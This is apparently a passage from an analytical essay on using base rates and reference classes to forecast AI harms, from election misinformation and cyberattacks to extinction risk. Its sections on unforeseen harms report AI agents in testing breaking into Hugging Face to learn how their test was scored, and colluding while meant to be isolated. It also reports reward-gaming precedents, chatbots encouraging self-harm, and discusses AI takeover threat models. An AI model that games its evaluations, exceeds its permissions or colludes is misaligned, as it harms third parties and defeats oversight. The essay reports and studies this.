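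The evidence for a small effect has gaps. WIRED's list, like any incident catalogue, includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, and Simon had published similar doubts in 2023, so both teams were partly evaluating their own forecasts. Nobody measured how many votes AI changed. An average effect of zero doesn't rule out a rare fake that swings a close race, and Daepp and colleagues mention a few fraudulent deepfakes that observers considered influential.

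Most of the 2024 warnings were about people using AI to lie, with less attention to chatbots' errors. Early evidence from the US midterms of November 2026 mostly concerns those errors. In the polling centre AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 21% of American adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) described a test in which 14% of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. If everyone in that 21% had asked one such question, about 3% of adults would have received a wrong or outdated answer. It is unknown how many people failed to vote because of such answers.

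### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, but released only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. It then released larger versions, and published the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

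Precedents suggested that the fear of AI-generated disinformation was exaggerated. People worried about photo retouching over a century ago, and a 1912 bill would have made it a crime in the United States to edit someone's photograph without their consent. The bill died in the Senate, and retouching did not destroy trust in photographs. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the hard part of a propaganda campaign is getting people to see the message, which text generators do not make easier.

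No wave of fake news followed the full release, and fears about AI before the 2020 American election largely did not come true. In 2023 Meta released a much stronger model, LLaMA, and news outlets repeated the warning. In late 2024, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay reported no evidence that anyone had used LLaMA or similar models to persuade voters on a large scale.

OpenAI's caution does not explain the good outcome, since anyone could use the full model after November 2019. But the warning looks better as a forecast about language models in general, because criminals and spies did start using more capable models for phishing several years later. A forecaster who marked the warning wrong in 2020 would have been right only about GPT-2.

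### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Twenty-six researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) in February 2018. They expected AI that already existed or was plausible within five years to make familiar attacks cheaper and new ones possible. For example, they predicted that criminals would use synthetic speech to impersonate people.

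At the time, the only publicly known attacks using AI were experiments by security researchers, so there was no direct record of harm. A wider reference class would have been a better guide, because criminals had adopted almost every useful communication technology before AI, including the telephone and email. In 2019, fraudsters reportedly used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company. In January 2024, others used a video call with fake colleagues to steal about $25 million from the engineering firm Arup.

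*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a website that compiles published reports of cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, lists 289 since January 2023.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work itself, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The evidence that attackers used AI is fairly good. Of the 289 cases, the compilers grade 146 as confirmed, usually because the AI company, the victim or an investigator had direct evidence, and 110 as strong. But only 57 cases have two or more independent publishers. The compilers also warn that they are counting reports, and security firms and AI companies now have more reason to look for AI and write about it. Increased reporting less easily explains the change in the last column. The share of reported attacks in which AI did some of the work itself rose from 16% in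 2025 to 45% in 2026, though reporters may favour the most striking cases.

Total reported cybercrime losses have not clearly accelerated since most criminals gained access to chatbots. The FBI's figure rose from $2.7 billion in 2018 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or about 40% a year, and then to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. Extending the 2018–2022 trend would therefore have overestimated losses in 2025, even without assuming any contribution from AI. AI may still have added to losses, if their growth would otherwise have slowed even more.

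The 2018 warning was therefore right about the kind of harm, but it included no estimate of the number of attacks or victims, so its accuracy on scale can't be scored.

### Job losses

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They asked machine learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to rate how automatable 702 occupations were, based on the skills they require. Readers often took the result as a forecast of unemployment, although Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

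Past automation gave reason to expect far smaller job losses. The economist James Bessen later found that, of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one by 2010, the lift operator. A forecaster could have made the same comparison in 2013, because the census records were already available. US payroll employment rose from about 136 million that year to about 156 million in 2023.

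Frey and Osborne had in mind a period running to about 2033, so the base rate could still prove wrong. Their ranking of occupations already looks poor. They gave software application developers a 4% chance of automation, among the lowest of any occupation. But software development is among the occupations most exposed to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in those occupations was falling behind. The ranking was based on experts' judgments of what machines could do in 2013, and different abilities mattered a decade later.

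The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2020*, based on a survey of large employers, predicted that machines would displace 85 million jobs in 26 economies by 2025 and that 97 million new ones would appear. Nobody counts jobs displaced by machines, so neither number can be checked. American employers alone lay off or dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, or 100 million in five, so even if all 85 million jobs had disappeared as predicted, the losses would have been hard to distinguish from normal turnover.

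### Harms that few people predicted

Some harms attracted little warning. In 2019, few people discussing the dangers of language models worried that users would become emotionally dependent on them. Yet in the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had been disturbed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk in private to ELIZA, a simple program he had written to imitate a therapist. In 2011, the psychologist Sherry Turkle wrote about her research on people's attachment to robots. These observations made the harm foreseeable, but they could not be used to estimate how often it would occur.

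The number of people exposed was even harder to foresee. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. A forecaster in 2018 who had guessed the rate correctly but expected a million users would have predicted 1,500. Attachment plausibly played a part in the worst cases, including some in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, though it is not always harmful.

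In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

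The motive had many precedents. For years, researchers had collected examples of AI systems that earned high scores in ways their designers had not intended, such as a program that won points in a boat-racing game by circling without finishing the race. A forecaster who matched cases by mechanism could therefore have predicted that agents would try to cheat on the test. But the record contained no case of agents attacking another company together, so a harm rate estimated from it would have been zero.

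### A tournament on long-term risks

Like the older technology forecasts, most of these warnings did not include probabilities. Forecasting tournaments do collect probabilities, but they ask mostly about things that are easy to measure.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. According to an account Hadshar wrote with the organisers, participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. They could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

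The organisers could not pay forecasters for being right about 2100, so for questions about the distant future they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for correctly guessing what the other participants will forecast. This encourages careful thought only if forecasters expect the others to think carefully too.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers scored 38 of the 172 questions and found that participants had greatly underestimated AI.

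| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 320,000 among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. As with the older technology forecasts, no standard uplift would have corrected both errors.

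Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual forecast. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

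The 38 questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons, so they did not test forecasts of harm from AI. Participants' accuracy on them was unrelated to how dangerous they thought AI would be in the long run.

### Forecasts made in 2016 and for 2025

An older survey did better on AI progress. In 2016 machine learning researchers estimated when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing simple computer programs. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of the tasks were feasible by early 2023, when the researchers had expected about nine to be. Their Brier score was 0.21, and it would have been worse if all their dates had been 50% later or earlier.

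That score is less impressive than it looks, because giving every task a 28% chance would have scored about 0.22. That chance matches the nine tasks the researchers expected AI to master. They were right about how many tasks AI would master, but only slightly better than the uniform guess at predicting which ones. Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which probably makes their forecasts look slightly worse than they were.

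The research group Epoch AI scored a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They were therefore more likely than most people to exaggerate the effects of AI.

| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result |
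|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
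| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, except that they underestimated hacking skill. Some of the starting values were already out of date, which made progress look faster than it was. A forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on every row except the last, where it would have been much closer than the median forecast.

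The revenue row matters most for forecasting harm, because revenue is a rough guide to how much people use AI. Someone who knew the harm rate but underestimated use as much as these forecasters underestimated revenue would have predicted about half the true harm. Many of the forecasters had assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold, even measured from a more accurate starting point of $6.4 billion.

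Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models could be. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. It removed a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored. The Brier score for the three is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. The ratings also measure what a model could help someone do, so a rating can rise without anyone being harmed.

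### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. Early answers suggest that the panel is still underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported a model that could complete tasks of 3.1 hours. Experts and superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the previous summer.

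In the same survey, 68% of experts and 67% of the public said AI would make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters. These answers hardly count as early warnings, since emotional dependence on chatbots was already in the news.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the next survey, covered harm directly and was conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 15% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected it to result from AI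 errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

The panel's cybercrime forecasts will be easier to check. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031. With rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at most kinds of work by 2030, the figure is $70 billion. Simply extending the growth of 2022 to 2025 gives

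$21 billion × (21/10.3)² ≈ $87 billion,

because 2031 is two three-year periods after 2025. The trend is therefore above even the median forecast for rapid AI progress, and close to the $93 billion to which experts gave a one in four chance in that case. Experts may have good reasons to expect growth to slow, as it did after 2022. But the tournament's participants could not beat a trend line, so a forecaster should want to hear those reasons before using the lower number.

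The panel's June and July 2026 survey covered benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* contains the clearest use of the outside view in the series. People around the world rate their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10, and most groups of forecasters expected this to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI progresses. Many pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average.

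### Did the outside view do better on social effects?

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that successful forecasts about AI have mainly concerned its technical side. The main example is Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the rough scale of computing power used for training in 2024. Most of his political and cultural predictions failed, including one that propaganda and censorship by AI would split the internet into rival ideological territories.

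Kokotajlo predicted technical trends well by extending them, but his reasoning about their consequences failed. A forecaster who expected society to change little would have done badly on the trends but better on the consequences. Elections, employment and public opinion fit this pattern. Each has many causes and a long record, so a single new technology seldom changes it much in a few years.

The pattern does not hold for harms that had no such record. Among the social outcomes above, the base rate was closer than the warning or the forecasters' median for the 2024 elections, GPT-2, job losses and public concern in 2025. It was little or no help for emotional dependence, the attack on Hugging Face and the growth in revenue. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, whether it helped depends on whether the forecaster in 2018 used the record of such attacks, which was empty, or the long record of criminals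 adopting new tools.

A four-to-three split is not evidence for either side, and the cases are not independent. The elections and GPT-2 cases are nearly the same, since both tested whether easily produced fake content would change people's minds. The comparison with capabilities is also uneven, because the best rule for predicting capabilities was to extend a trend, which uses a system's own history rather than the outcomes of similar cases.

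It is also early to judge these predictions. For new medicines that needed safety action, the first action typically came about four years after approval, and ChatGPT had been available for four years in November 2026. Systems that can run a cyberattack largely on their own are much newer.

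## Can past cases say anything about unprecedented catastrophe?

Some people have estimated the chance that AI will kill everyone on Earth, a harm with no past cases. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI behave as its developers intend, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one.

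Nobody had observed a tool exactly like the health service's assistant either, but the officials could compare it with nurse lines. At least two researchers have looked for past events that resemble a catastrophe caused by AI.

### Species, inventions and asteroids

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to and estimated how often each had led to extinction or something comparable. The table gives the averages for the first fifty years after the event.

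| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable species | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that people could have feared would end humanity | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect, such as cars and medicines | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
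| All classes, weighted | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The species class received the most weight, because many arguments about AI rest on the comparison with humans and other animals. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached them, so if AI is to humans as humans were to those animals, the base rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had wiped out a species. Averaging over the eight living great ape species lowers the rate to about 6%, and averaging over the 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.1%. The rate therefore depends on whether superhuman AI is more like a human or more like an average primate, which we can't learn from the fossil record.

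For inventions, the record contains no extinctions, so a simple base rate would be zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this with a standard correction that adds half an extinction and one extra invention to the record:

chance = 0.5 / (N + 1),

where N is the number of threatening inventions so far. The published figures imply 9 broad categories of such inventions, which gives 5%, or 81 separate inventions, which gives 0.6%. The correction supplies the whole of both answers. As with a clean pilot, nine tries without a disaster exclude very little, since even a 40% chance of extinction each time would leave a 1% chance of surviving all nine.

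The class of known threats received the second-most weight. These threats show how hard it is to kill every human, but Freitas-Groff thought their rates were probably too low for AI, because an AI with goals might pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. The class of existing AI systems received little weight because so few incidents have killed anyone. Its published geometric mean is also higher than its published maximum, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

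### Why the average matters so much

Freitas-Groff's two overall averages differ by a factor of more than 100. Within the species class alone they differ by a factor of 13.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to exactly how small the smallest estimate is, which is the hardest thing to know. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to just two estimates, 6.7% from the species class and 0.0054% from the known threats. The arithmetic mean is about 3.4%, half the higher figure, and the geometric mean is 0.19%. If the known threats were ten times less dangerous, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.06%.

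For this purpose the arithmetic mean is easier to defend. A forecaster who thinks there is a 1% chance that the species class is the right guide must put the chance of extinction at 0.067% or more from that class alone. That is twice the geometric average of 0.032%, so someone who gives the species class more weight than any other can't consistently end up at 0.032%. Defenders of the geometric mean reply that it works well for pooling the opinions of several forecasters, but reference classes are rival descriptions of one event, and only some of them fit.

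The arithmetic mean also has a weakness in that it mostly reflects the most alarming classes, so one badly chosen class can account for most of the result. Freitas-Groff published both averages, called the exercise rough, and gave a full range from one in 10,000 to one in six.

### Counting catastrophes

Unprecedented catastrophes have no past record, so the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started with smaller disasters. His *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to find events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, a threshold COVID-19 falls well short of. The 17 events he found were eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

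Eleven events have each killed at least 1% of humanity since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Events ten times as deadly were about a tenth as common, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.2% for an event that kills 10% of humanity, or 5% over 25 years. The world has been calmer since about 1960, but with a 2% yearly rate, a quiet spell of that length would happen about a quarter of the time.

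These base rates are real but rough, and they don't extend to extinction. If the same proportion held at every scale, an event that killed everyone would have a 0.02% chance each year. We would then expect about 40 such events in the roughly 200,000 years humans have existed, and none has happened. The true probability must fall below that proportion somewhere beyond the recorded cases, but the record can't show where. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a forum post that fits many kinds of curve to six centuries of war deaths, estimates astronomically low odds of extinction from war.

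One might object to any argument from human survival that nobody would be here to record extinction. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors will tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would produce. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide. This helps us estimate the risk from asteroids and volcanoes, which have threatened humans throughout their existence, but not the risk from AI, which is too new to have such a record.

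### Which class AI belongs in

Steinhardt makes a more useful argument about causes. He says "new technology" is a poor reference class for catastrophe because people have invented many technologies and none has directly caused a disaster of this size. A forecaster who knows only that AI is a technology should therefore stay close to the base rate.

He then looked at what did cause the disasters, including the extinctions of other species, and found three main groups:

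- natural events that are large from the start, such as changes in climate
- organisms that copy themselves and are new to their victims, such as diseases and invasive species
- organised groups of people seeking land, resources or power

A cause must either start at a global scale or be able to reach it. Software can be copied and adapted quickly, and developers could train AI systems to cooperate in much larger numbers than people do. Steinhardt concludes that AI, unlike almost any other technology, shares properties with the second and third groups.

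This is matching by mechanism, and it also improves on Freitas-Groff's species class. Steinhardt points out that most predators never wipe out their prey, because prey evolve defences and predators starve when prey become scarce. The exceptions are predators that are new to an area and can eat something else when that prey runs low. Humans met both conditions, and large mammals survived best in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans. This suggests that superior ability alone is not enough to wipe out another species, so the forecaster should ask whether AI would depend on people to keep running.

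However, nobody can calculate from Steinhardt's list what share of new self-replicating organisms become catastrophes, because it includes the epidemics that killed 1% of humanity but not the new diseases that killed a few villages and vanished. Catalogues of AI incidents have the same missing denominator. Steinhardt used the historical record to estimate a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, then added 10 percentage points for AI based on his own reasoning.

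### The case against using such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore these probabilities. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They argue that a probability can be justified only by past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's judgment, and they think all three fail for AI existential risk.

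The more similar the processes that produce past cases and a new event, the better those cases predict it. They work best for coin tosses. They work less well for car accidents, where an insurer's estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, and less well again for political events. Greece's possible exit from the euro had no exact precedent in 2015, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations or with countries leaving treaties. Narayanan and Kapoor consider past cases far less useful for predicting extinction by AI, because animal extinctions and industrial revolutions provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

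A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, but nobody has a theory for AI equivalent to the one for asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an impact that would wipe out humanity, though none has happened, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide.

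Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published chart.

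### Could anyone detect an inflated estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to question whether trusting the forecaster with the better record can settle such a dispute. One forecaster knows the true chance of every event. Another also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. The two answer different questions, and the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

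The forecasters then disagree about only one event in 100, and by less than a percentage point. If the floor is ε, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse on average by

ε³/3 = 0.01³/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

A gap this small is hard to distinguish from luck. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the standard error of an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), which shrinks to the size of the gap only after roughly a trillion forecasts. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, requires about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically inflates small risks.

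The calculation is correct, but the conclusion is too strong. Most of the luck comes from giving the forecasters different questions and from including questions on which they agree. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under either scoring rule. A cruder test needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, because the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, if they were right.

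A tournament could collect 300 such questions, for example about coups or dam failures, but this wouldn't answer the deeper objection that skill at forecasting those events may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about a forecaster who predicts elections well and then announces that aliens will land within a year.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. For anyone who does rely on the numbers, they recommend the superforecasters' over the experts'. The tournament's later results weaken that advice, because the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. But forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions was unrelated to their long-run views, so the results don't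 support the experts' 3% either.

### Replies

Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in defense of forecasting in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that anyone who calls a risk negligible has made a forecast, using a word that readers will interpret differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asks by how much. Governments can't avoid judging the size of a risk by declining to estimate it, because spending nothing on it treats it as small.

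One of her examples inadvertently shows the value of numbers. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and the chance of a certain huge cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the chance of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These beliefs are contradictory, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction after it gives at least a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, ten times the person's starting figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if the person had said only "very unlikely".

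Her evidence that such forecasts work is less convincing. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still dismissing it. But unlike people forecasting extinction, these users had an earlier Russian invasion of Ukraine to go on, could see troops gathering, and were answering a question that closed within about a year.

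Another objection, from a reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof, and by favouring policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This is a defensible principle about government, but it isn't evidence about AI. Someone who thinks the burden falls on companies building a possibly dangerous product would favour the opposite policy while knowing no more about the risk.

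*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* takes that side, arguing that even a 1% chance that we develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive justifies urgent research and precautions. This argument requires only a threshold, which is easier to agree on than a precise estimate. But Freitas-Groff's two averages fall on either side of 1%, so people who disagree about which average to use would still disagree about whether the risk reaches the threshold.

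Another commenter noticed that it is unclear what forecasters giving these probabilities assume people will do. Astronomers can state the risk an asteroid would pose if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful. A 3% forecast implies a very different danger depending on whether the forecaster expects strict regulation or none. Separate forecasts for each policy would fix this, but few published figures are of that kind.

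### The argument since 2025

Newer estimates have not converged. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that Metaculus users in March 2026 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, about 3 percentage points of it from AI. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean estimate before a Harvard event on the subject was 50.5%.

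The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the choice of who answers it. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among respondents asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million among those asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which AI models continually update their estimates of catastrophic risks. The institute's expert panel estimated a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by the middle of the century. The best models now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters do, and the same model can be asked an identically worded question every day, which should make changes in its estimate more meaningful. But models, like people,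 have no past human extinctions to learn from.

Hubinger's 10% estimate set off the latest round of argument. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She also misstated his ten-year estimate as a chance of extinction by 2030, which shortens the period to about four years. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was similarly scathing about people who make up a number because the question is too complicated.

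Reference classes are of some use here because they show how strong a person's other evidence must be to justify their forecast. Freitas-Groff's arithmetic average of the classes for the first ten years of superhuman AI is about 1%, or odds of 1 to 95. Hubinger's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence that is more than ten times as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't. Compared with the fifty-year average of 3.75%, the superforecasters' 0.38% requires evidence of about the same strength in the opposite direction, unless they doubt that superhuman AI will arrive. These comparisons can't settle the disagreement, partly because starting from the geometric average would require much stronger evidence for Hubinger's 10%. But either side could name its evidence, and critics could then examine it.

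### When the number matters

The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be about the danger from AI. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the case for joining, which is that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

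With 8.2 billion people alive, Freitas-Groff's lower average of 0.032% implies an expected 2.6 million deaths, and the higher average of 3.75% implies about 310 million. A measure that removed a tenth of the risk would save an expected 260,000 lives at the lower average or 31 million at the higher. If outside testing of new models reduced the risk that much, it would be worth paying for at either average, so the disagreement between them wouldn't affect that decision.

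But the tenth is invented, and so was Gowers's 0.1. Nobody has a record of how much any policy changes the chance of extinction, and people disagree about whether the most drastic policies would raise or lower it. Supporters of a halt to AI development think it would reduce the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would increase it. A higher estimate of the danger makes that dispute more important but doesn't help settle it. Past cases could help more with the dispute, since governments have tried to hold back nuclear weapons, biological weapons and human cloning, and researchers could count the outcomes of those attempts.

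## How can past cases be combined with tests and monitoring of the new system?

A small trial cannot measure the risk of human extinction, but the health service can run one for the assistant by giving it to some patients before the rest and counting the serious harms. The officials will then have one harm rate from the older tools and another from the assistant, and will have to decide how far to trust each.

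### Revising a base rate

The officials' starting estimate is the gamma distribution based on the three older tools, with a mean of 3 harms per million uses and a shape of 3. This estimate carries as much weight as observing 3 harms in 1 million uses of the assistant. The older tools' record covers four times as many uses, but it counts for less because it comes from other tools.

To revise the estimate, the officials add the new harms and the new uses to it:

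revised rate = (3 + new harms) / (1 million + new uses).

Suppose past cases count as much as seeing 3 serious harms in 1 million uses of the new system, and a limited release then produces 5 serious harms in 500,000 uses. Together that makes 8 harms in 1.5 million uses, or about 5.3 per million. The forecast for 10 million uses rises from 30 harms to about 53, with a 90% chance that the total will be between about 25 and 90.

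Data from the release alone would suggest a rate of 10 harms per million uses. The revised rate is only a third of the way from 3 to 10, because the release supplied a third of the 1.5 million uses. This is the formula Kahneman and Tversky offered for the publisher's novel, with ρ equal to one third. After 2 million uses of the release, its data would have two thirds of the weight.

Five harms should also make the officials doubt the reference class, since their starting estimate gave only a 4.5% chance of five or more. Suppose they had been 80% sure that the older tools were a fair guide, and had expected about 10 harms per million if they weren't, with a very wide range (a gamma distribution with a shape of 1). Their starting rate would have been 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 per million. Five harms are more than twice as likely if the class doesn't apply, so their doubt rises from 20% to about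 40%, and the revised rate is 7.2 per million, or 72 harms.

### When to stop the release

Officials who choose a stopping rule before the release will find it harder to explain harms away afterwards. For example, they might accept up to 6 serious harms per million uses, because delays in seeing a doctor also hurt people, and stop if the revised rate goes above that.

| Uses so far | Harms expected at 3 per million | Harms that would stop the release |
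|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.75 | 5 |
| 500,000 | 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 million | 3 | 10 |
| 2 million | 6 | 16 |

If the older tools are a fair guide, as the table assumes, five harms in 500,000 uses would not stop the release, although there is about a one in three chance that the true rate is above 6. With the 20% doubt about that assumption included, the same five harms give a revised rate of 7.2, which is over the limit.

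The table also assumes that officials hear of every harm immediately. If they have not yet heard of half the harms from the release, the 5 known harms should be treated as the total from only 250,000 uses, and the revised rate is 8/1.25 = 6.4, which is also over the limit. Experience with new medicines suggests that such delays can be long.

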